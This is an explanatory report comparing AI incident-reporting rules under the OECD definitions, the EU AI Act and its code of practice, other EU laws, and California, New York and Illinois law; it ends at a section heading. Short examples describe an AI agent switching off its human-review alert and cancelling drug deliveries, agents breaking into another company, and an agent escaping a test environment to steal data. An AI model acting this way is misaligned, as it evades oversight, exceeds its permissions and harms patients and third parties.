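# How AI incident reporting rules fit together across countries and international codes

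## What is an AI incident report, and why must different reporting rules fit together?

An AI incident report is an account of a specific event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, sent to a body that can act on the information or learn from it. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have long filed such reports, but the practice is new for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) surveyed the field in July 2025 and found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that people can put to many uses. California, New York and Illinois now have their own laws, which the law firm Morrison Foerster compares in a client note, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

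*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers test a model before release for the failures they can think of, but real use produces others. Incident reporting exists so that someone learns about those other failures. Legislatures have each written their own rules about who must be told, what triggers a report and how quickly it must arrive. A company whose product fails in three countries may therefore owe three different reports, one report or none.

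### Incident, hazard, near miss

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024) set it out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* after a review of more than thirty standards, frameworks and laws. The definitions classify events by whether harm has already happened. They are guidance and don't require anyone to report anything.

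An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
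- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a real case in which an Atlanta man spent ten days in jail over a handbag theft in Louisiana because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his face to the thief's.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of the same harms. Suppose the maker of a hospital dosing tool discovers that it sometimes reads a weight in pounds as kilograms. No patient has yet received a wrong dose, so this is a hazard. If the tool then recommends a double dose and a pharmacist catches it before a nurse gives the drug, that is a near miss, an event that came close to being an incident but caused no qualifying harm. The OECD does not have a separate category for near misses and counts them as hazards.

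If nobody catches the error and the patient dies, the event is a serious AI incident. Perset and Aranda keep the same four kinds of harm for this category but set a higher threshold for each: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm or violation for the other two. They aligned the wording with a late draft of the EU AI Act, which uses "serious incident" for events that trigger its reporting duties. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

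The notes beneath the definitions broaden them. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and deliberate misuse counts as use. Training a model on proprietary material could be an incident even before anyone outside the company has used the model, because the training itself may infringe copyright. Several small incidents can together count as a serious one.

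Definitions of an AI incident differ mostly on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to fill, includes "near harm" in its definition, as do Wei and Heim. The OECD and the EU AI Act require actual harm. Incident counts from different sources therefore can't be compared without first checking how each source defines an incident.

The choice matters because near misses are common. In a study by Mansouri and colleagues, cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of the safety incidents that one hospital's staff reported caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow the same proportions. If they do, a system that collects only harmful incidents will miss most failures and record the rest only after the harm has happened.

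### Two kinds of report

In AI policy, "reporting" refers to two very different activities. An incident report describes a specific failure and goes to an authority, usually by a deadline and often in confidence. A report on practices is a public account of how a company manages risk, including how it would handle an incident.

AI incident reporting is easy to confuse with the Hiroshima reporting framework because the OECD works on both. In early 2025 it published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out a common format for describing incidents. In the same months it launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct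 implementation*, the first answers were due by 15 April 2025, the OECD encourages yearly updates, and a listing on its website is not an endorsement or certification. Perset and colleagues treat the two as separate mechanisms and suggest studying how they align.

A company could answer every question in the Hiroshima framework fully and honestly without having told any authority about an accident last week. Readers also learn little from a prompt report of one accident about whether the company would notice the next one.

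### Who knows what

One party rarely has all the information about an AI failure. The developer, who trained the model or built the system, has the technical logs and knows which version was running. The deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system made by someone else, knows what the system was doing that day and who was relying on it. An affected third party, such as the man in the Atlanta jail, may not be a customer of either. That person may be the only one who knows that harm occurred, and may not know that AI was involved.

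People tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll of consumers cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of those with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Automated monitoring does not make up for the reports that authorities miss. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than monitors had raised 38.3% of the incidents they examined in generative AI cloud services.

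A regulator that receives an incident report can investigate, order changes and impose fines. An emergency or security agency tries to limit damage while it is still happening; California's law, for example, sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Public databases collect submissions from anyone or reports from the press. The OECD builds its database, the AI Incidents Monitor, from press coverage because, according to its *AI Incidents* page, many incidents never become public in any other way. Such databases have made AI failures visible, but Wei and Heim judge that they often lack the detail needed to learn from an event, and that industry and government have yet to support them adequately.

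### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and rail, and identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems can differ. They wrote for American policymakers, but the same dimensions also work for comparing reporting systems anywhere.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm; accountability for harm done |
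| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| What happens after a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

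In the fourth row, Wei and Heim use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD does, to mean a flaw in the system itself. The flaw becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world.

The policy goal shapes most of the other choices. A pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake, so a system meant for learning needs protections that a system meant for accountability cannot easily give. Wei and Heim's model for a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator handed its administration to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports. With certain exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers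 compete hard and share little, which makes them look more like the railways than the airlines.

How well a mandatory reporting system works depends heavily on how the duty is worded. Kesari (2023), another of Wei and Heim's sources, studied American state laws on reporting data breaches. Where companies had to report to the state's attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

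The grid has no rows for deadlines or territory, and a comparison across borders needs both. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents. Some set no reporting period, and the periods in the others differed too much to compare. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report, so "mandatory" in the fifth row can mean very different things.

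### What it means for rules to fit together

Interoperability is the ability of separate regimes to use each other's reports without becoming identical. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024), a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes it as a spectrum that runs from rules with the same content to rules that contradict each other, so that no company can obey both. The usual problem falls between these extremes, where a company can comply with both sets of rules but has to do the work twice and ends up with inconsistent practices. The study covers the documents that accompany AI models, but its description fits incident reports just as well.

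The European Commission has a framework for connecting public services in general, and it separates legal, organisational, semantic and technical layers. A similar division works for incident reports, with four levels:

- Shared meanings: authorities use the same words for the same events, or at least know how their words differ.
- Shared data fields: reports record the same facts in the same form, such as the name and version of the system, so that a search can match them. The OECD's common format is an attempt at this.
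- Legal recognition of another regime's report: a company that has properly reported under one set of rules has thereby met its duty under another. The laws of California, New York and Illinois allow this for federal reporting rules that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, Morrison Foerster explain.
- Working channels between authorities: named people in different governments can pass a report on lawfully, securely and in time to matter.

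A hypothetical case shows what each level is for. A Californian company trains a general-purpose model. A Dutch software firm uses it to build an agent that orders hospital supplies, and hospitals in Belgium, New York and Japan buy the product. After an update to the model, the agent starts doing two things without being told to: it switches off the alert that pauses its orders for a human to check, and it cancels deliveries that it rates as too expensive. In Belgium, a ward runs out of a drug and a patient dies. In New York, a pharmacist notices the shortage and borrows stock from a nearby hospital. In Japan, the agent has switched off the alert but has not yet cancelled any deliveries.

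In the OECD's terms, the same update caused a serious AI incident in Belgium, a near miss in New York and a hazard in Japan. Whether any of these is reportable depends on each place's law, so the developer has to work out its obligations separately for each one, when its engineers know least about the cause. An account written for the shortest deadline will contain guesses that the developer later corrects, and officials who hold different versions may mistake the correction for a contradiction. Legal recognition would let the company write one account and keep it up to date.

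The authorities have the worse problem. Belgian officials know that someone died but not why, and to them it looks like a failure of stock control. Officials in New York may hear nothing, because nobody was hurt. The developer can see from its logs that the agent disabled the alert in all three countries, but may not know that anyone died. Only someone who combines this information can see that the update is at fault and that Japanese hospitals should stop using the agent today. Shared definitions would let an official in Brussels recognise the New York near miss as the same failure, and a shared field for the model's version would let a computer find it. Neither would help the hospital in Japan without a working channel for passing on the information.

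Overlapping reports are useful if someone can match them. Dolbeer (2015), another of Wei and Heim's sources, studied collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, which people report through one main system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7% that also came from other sources. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list even how to count incidents as an open problem, because it is unsettled whether the same failure in many separate deployments is one incident or many.

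Fitting reporting rules together carries risks. Howell and Ifayemi warn against agreeing on the lowest common denominator. A regime that recognises reports made under a weaker regime also takes on that regime's weaknesses. Sharing details of a security flaw too widely can help attackers. It is also unsettled when an AI incident should be escalated to international coordination. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for this and proposed eight.

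Perset and colleagues urged governments to align their reporting schemes before setting them up, because doing it afterwards would be costly and inefficient. The EU had already passed its AI Act by then, and American states later wrote their own laws, so governments now mostly have to align rules that already exist.

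## Who must report AI incidents to whom in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents, one for AI models and one for AI systems. Article 55 requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Article 73 covers companies that supply AI systems for uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or scoring loan applicants. They usually report to a regulator in the country where the incident happened.

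Both duties are binding law, but only Article 55 has much practical effect today. It has applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that ignore it. Article 73 formally began to apply the same day. However, a law passed a few weeks earlier had postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will bind almost nobody before December 2027.

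Both articles use the term "serious incident", which covers much the same harms as the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident.

### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

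Such a provider must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the article's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The report goes to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate". The article doesn't set a deadline in days, list what the report must contain, or define when a national authority should get a copy.

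The first two come from a voluntary document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter sets out commitments for these providers, and Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. Independent experts led the drafting. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025 after three drafts.

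A company that signs the chapter promises to look for incidents as well as report those it hears about. According to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company watches media reports, research papers and incident databases, and gives downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report problems to it. These steps matter because several contracts often separate a model's developer from the person who was hurt.

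The company then sends at least two reports, and more if the problem drags on:

- an initial report, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm
- an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident
- a final report within 60 days of the resolution

Together these cover when the incident happened, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause. The company won't know all of this after two days, so the sequence lets it report early and add the rest later.

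The Commission has also published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates it to 4 November 2025 and notes that its fields follow Commitment 9. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives companies some reassurance, but it is not a promise to keep the report out of enforcement.

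#### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to the Wikipedia article. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter includes the incident commitment, so xAI has made that commitment too. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey Article 55. Signatories may use the code to show compliance until a European technical standard exists, while other companies must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. A non-signatory that took three weeks to report a power failure, for example, would have to explain why that was not "undue delay" when its competitors had promised to report within two days. The Commission could reasonably use the code as a benchmark, but it can't enforce the code as law against a company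 that never signed.

According to the recitals of the 2026 amending law, codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and signing one does not create a presumption of compliance. If a signatory misses the code's deadline, the legal question is still whether it broke Article 55.

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the Act.

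### Suppliers of high-risk systems

The Act defines two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification and running critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws. AI is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Medical devices are one example.

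When such a system causes a serious incident, its provider must report it to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) of the member state where it occurred. If the incident occurred in more than one member state, *Article 73*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a report in each. If the location can't be determined, the Commission's draft guidance would use the deployer's place of business, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

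The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets a final reporting deadline for each kind of harm, which the table compares with the code's deadlines for models.

| Event | Article 73 (binding, high-risk systems) | Code of practice (voluntary, most capable models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
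| Widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, breach of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete; no date set | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

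The code's main addition to the Act's own categories is a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which the law firm BCLP describes in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This limit covers the failures that developers of powerful models fear most, such as the theft of a model.

The deadlines in the two columns also start at different moments. Article 73 counts from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes the code's 15 days as running from when the company learns that its model was involved. A developer could know about an accident for a month before making that connection from its logs, and the code's 15 days would start only then. This is reasonable, because a developer can't report its model's involvement before it knows about it, but it also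 gives companies with poor logs more time to report.

Article 73 has no equivalent of the four-weekly updates. A provider may send an incomplete report in order to report on time and complete it later, but the article sets no deadline for completing it.

#### After the report

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is more important for AI than for most products, because an engineer can replace a faulty model within minutes and leave nothing to examine.

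The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it also informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. The national authorities notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission should therefore have information from all the member states, which no single provider or national authority has.

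The company whose product failed remains in charge of the investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, criticises this arrangement for the most capable models. OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

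#### What deployers must do

A hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system (the deployer) usually learns of an incident before the company that made the system (the provider). Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must make the Article 73 report in the provider's place.

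Article 55 places no matching duty on businesses that use or build on a general-purpose model. They can report incidents to the developer through the channel the code asks signatories to provide, but the incident articles don't require this.

In the hospital example from the previous section, a Dutch firm built an agent on a Californian company's model, the agent cancelled deliveries of a drug, and a patient in Belgium died. Ordering supplies is not one of the uses in Annex III, and ordering software is unlikely to count as a medical device. The agent is probably not high-risk, so neither the Dutch firm nor the Belgian hospital owes a report under Article 73 or Article 26. The only AI Act report comes from the Californian developer, if its model has systemic risk and someone tells it about the death. That report goes to Brussels, and the Belgian authority gets a copy only "as appropriate".

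### When high-risk reports go to Brussels

For some high-risk systems the AI Office takes the place of the national authority. The change comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. It makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two kinds of system:

- a system built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or group developed both
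- a system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under EU law

If a company trains a model and also sells a CV-sorting tool built on it, the AI Office receives the incident reports about the tool, but if a different company builds the tool, a national authority receives them. Even when one company makes both the model and the tool, the Omnibus leaves some sensitive areas with national authorities, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts, financial institutions and AI in regulated products.

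The deadlines stay the same, but the information reaches national authorities by a different route. The AI Office must promptly pass it to the market surveillance authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, whereas under the ordinary rule the authority where the harm happened is the first to know. If a provider based in Ireland has an incident in Poland, the Omnibus guarantees a copy only to the Irish authority. The AI Office can still tell the Polish authority, and the authorities are expected to cooperate under the Act. A national authority that suspects an infringement can also ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must reply within four months on whether it will act.

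### Why Article 73 has little to apply to yet

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed the Act's central rules on high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) because, according to its recitals, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

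The legislators did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, and the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date. The reporting duty is therefore formally in force, but it binds only "providers of high-risk AI systems", and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider has to report under Article 73. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and no court has yet ruled on it. The deployer's duty in Article 26 is directly postponed, because that article is in one of the postponed sections.

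Many systems will remain exempt from reporting even after December 2027. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new rules start. If even one unit was sold before that date, the exemption also covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027, keep the design unchanged for years, and never have to file an Article 73 report about it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private buyers.

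The exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even though unchanged systems are not obviously safer. But AI makers tend to change their products often, so fewer of them may qualify than lift makers would under a similar exemption.

### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft on 26 September 2025, together with a draft reporting form. It took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). At the end of May 2026 the page still listed both documents as drafts. No final version appears to have been published since, though the Omnibus has made the guidance much less urgent.

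The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as both an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and a way to hold providers accountable. These aims are hard to combine in one system. The draft covers only high-risk systems. As A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out, it does not cover Article 55. The closest thing to guidance on that article is the code of practice and the November 2025 form.

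In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes each incident arises from one system and one failure. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. No single provider could easily have identified the incident as its own. This is a serious objection because the reporting duty begins when one provider finds a causal link to one system.

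They also wrote that the guidelines would become legally binding in August 2026, which overstates their legal force. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law and will influence how authorities apply it, but the duty to report comes from Article 73.

### Complaints and tip-offs

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complained that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. The AI Office now runs three channels that partly fill this gap. Nobody is required to use them, and submissions made through them are not incident reports in the sense of Articles 55 and 73.

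Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes all three channels. Any person or organisation can file a complaint about a system that the AI Office supervises, but they must give a name and contact details and can't use this form to complain about a breach of the duties on general-purpose models. Insiders, such as engineers and contractors, can use a secure inbox to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The third channel is for companies that build systems on someone else's model. According to the Commission's page *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, they can complain if they think the model's provider has broken its duties, including by failing to report a serious incident.

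A patient or job applicant who thinks a developer has hidden an incident it had to report under Article 55 has no dedicated form for saying so. The developer's employees have one, as do business customers that have built something on its model, though these customers may not want to accuse a supplier they depend on.

### Powers and fines

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce Article 55. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

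The Commission plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with a company's experts, rather than fines. It will use its formal powers when talking is not enough, according to its page on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Edwin Weijdema of the data-backup company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine, which seems right for a company whose revenue depends on one or two models.

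The sanctions behind Article 73 are less uniform. Member states write their own penalty rules within the limits of Article 99 of the Act, which sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of a list of duties. The list includes Article 26, so a hospital that fails to pass on news of an incident risks a fine up to that maximum. Article 73 is not on the list, but a provider with no procedure for reporting incidents would still break a listed duty, because the Act requires one as part of quality management. A provider that has a good procedure and ignores it would face whatever penalty national law sets.

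The AI Office has no such gap for the systems it supervises, because the Omnibus lets it apply the same maximum penalty to a breach of any provision that applies to them, including those missing from the list. It can also inspect business premises, order a company to keep data, and charge periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. Two providers that hide the same kind of incident could therefore face quite different penalties, depending on who trained the underlying model.

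### One event, several EU laws

An AI incident is often also a security incident or a data breach, and the EU already had reporting rules for both. The four other laws most likely to apply are NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations; the GDPR, the general data protection law; DORA, which covers the digital resilience of the financial sector; and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected devices and software.

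| Law | Who reports | What triggers it | Who receives it | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations, such as hospitals and energy companies | Significant security incident | National cyber incident team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| GDPR | The organisation that controls the personal data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
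| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major IT incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after noticing it, then further reports |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected devices and software | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | National cyber incident team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |

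The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules are the newest. They took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the law's other requirements, according to *Connected Devices And Software* (2026), a law firm's note published on Mondaq.

NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act require a first report within 24 hours, sooner than any deadline in the AI Act, usually because an attacker may still be inside the network. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline falls between the AI Act's two-day limit and its limits of 10 and 15 days. The four laws also put the duty to report on different parties. If an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and steals customer records from another company, the victim may have to send a NIS2 warning within 24 hours and a GDPR notice within 72 hours. The developer, if it has signed the code and the breach is serious, has five days from learning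 of its model's involvement to tell the AI Office. The cyber authority would hear of the theft first, from a victim that may not know an AI agent was responsible.

#### How Article 73 avoids duplicate reports

Article 73 contains two exceptions for providers that already report incidents under other rules. If a provider of a system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III is subject to another EU law with equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights law. The same limit applies to medical devices, whose makers have long had to report deaths and injuries to health authorities. Each member state chooses which authority receives the reports of fundamental rights breaches involving these devices.

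The draft guidance treats DORA as equivalent, according to A&O Shearman. For example, an attacker might tamper with a credit-scoring system that a bank built itself, taking it offline for a day and causing it to reject applicants because of their ethnic origin once it is running again. The bank would report the attack and the outage under DORA. DORA does not cover the discrimination, so from December 2027 the bank would also have to report that under Article 73, within 15 days. If the attacker copied personal data, the bank would have to file a GDPR notice as well. The bank's financial supervisor will normally also be its market surveillance authority for AI, so one office could receive two reports of the same event on different forms.

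Whether either exception applies depends on the provider's position. A maker of toys or lifts that contain high-risk AI qualifies for neither, because its products fall under Annex I and are not medical devices. The Omnibus, however, removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73 and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. AI in aircraft also falls under that industry's own safety law.

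Article 55 has no exception of this kind. A model developer that has already fully reported a breach to a cyber authority must still report it to the AI Office if it is a serious incident. A proposed single EU entry point would let companies file several reports in one place, but the reporting duties would remain separate.

The exceptions in Article 73 also refer only to EU law, so a company cannot qualify for them by reporting to an authority in California or Japan, however complete the report is.

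## Who must report AI incidents to whom in the United States?

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Channel NewsAsia's September 2026 explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, concludes that a company may have no clear obligation to publicly disclose alarming behaviour it sees in testing, unless the event also involves a data breach, harms consumers or affects investors.

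California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In October 2026 the White House told developers that they must also disclose incidents to the federal government, but it set no penalty and no means of enforcement. A week later three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents.

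### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It requires frontier developers to report incidents. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later changes. That threshold is ten times the one the EU uses to presume systemic risk.

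In California, a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. "Critical safety incident" covers a short list of serious events, such as a death after the developer loses control of a model.

The deadline drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The company must work out which authority suits the emergency, such as the police, and notify it. If a model's failure has killed someone but nobody else is at risk, the company still has 15 days. The National Law Review note at one point gives 24 hours for any incident involving death or serious injury, which is stricter than the act, but it states the rule correctly later.

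The act is less clear about whether a company that has warned the police must also report to the Office of Emergency Services. It makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour duty without specifying whether the 24-hour report replaces the later one. The safer reading is that the company must make both reports, because the state office is the one that must review incidents and summarise them each year.

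#### A short report and a small fine

The report can be brief. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain words, and whether the incident was linked to the developer's internal use of the model. The act doesn't require the root cause or the corrective action, which the EU's code of practice requires from its signatories. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to, so the Office of Emergency Services could receive only one paragraph, on the fifteenth day.

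Another part of the act partly makes up for this for large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to investigate every incident, it breaks the law by skipping an investigation.

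The fines also apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that does a huge training run must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't. The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation, including each failure to report. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The EU's maximum fine for a model provider is at least 3% of annual revenue.

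#### Who else can report, and what happens next

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services through the same mechanism developers use. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Businesses that use a frontier developer's model have no duty to report, just as they have none under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

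The act protects some employees who report problems themselves. Employees of a frontier developer who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the act, and the company can't punish them for it. A large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on its response. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

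The Office of Emergency Services' main power under SB 53 is to share information. The office or the attorney general may send a report to the governor, the state legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The act does not name other states or foreign governments as possible recipients. It also does not give the office power to investigate an incident, demand documents or order a company to change a model.

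The public will learn little about individual incidents. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an anonymized annual summary that combines the reports. The exemption covers public records requests but doesn't explicitly bar a plaintiff who sues the developer from obtaining the same report.

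Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are closer to reports on practices than to incident reports. The state could learn from them about a danger before it causes an incident, although the developers make the assessments themselves.

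SB 53 does not limit the reporting duty to events in California. If the Belgian patient's death in the hospital example counted as a critical safety incident, the Californian developer would have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, even though nobody in California was hurt.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers much less time. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. Lawmakers amended the act in early 2026 to bring it closer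 to California's law.

Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a developer subject to both New York's and California's laws may have to report to New York up to 12 days before its California report is due. California's report goes to an emergency agency, which mostly needs to know whether people are in danger, while New York's goes to a financial regulator, which is used to examining how a company is run.

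Illinois's SB 315 also requires reports of critical incidents. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the state has also added safety audits. An audit could find an incident that the developer missed or chose not to report, which a reporting duty can't do if it depends entirely on the developer's judgement. SB 315 has its own terms, so a developer can't assume that meeting California's timetable is enough in Illinois.

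### The White House demand

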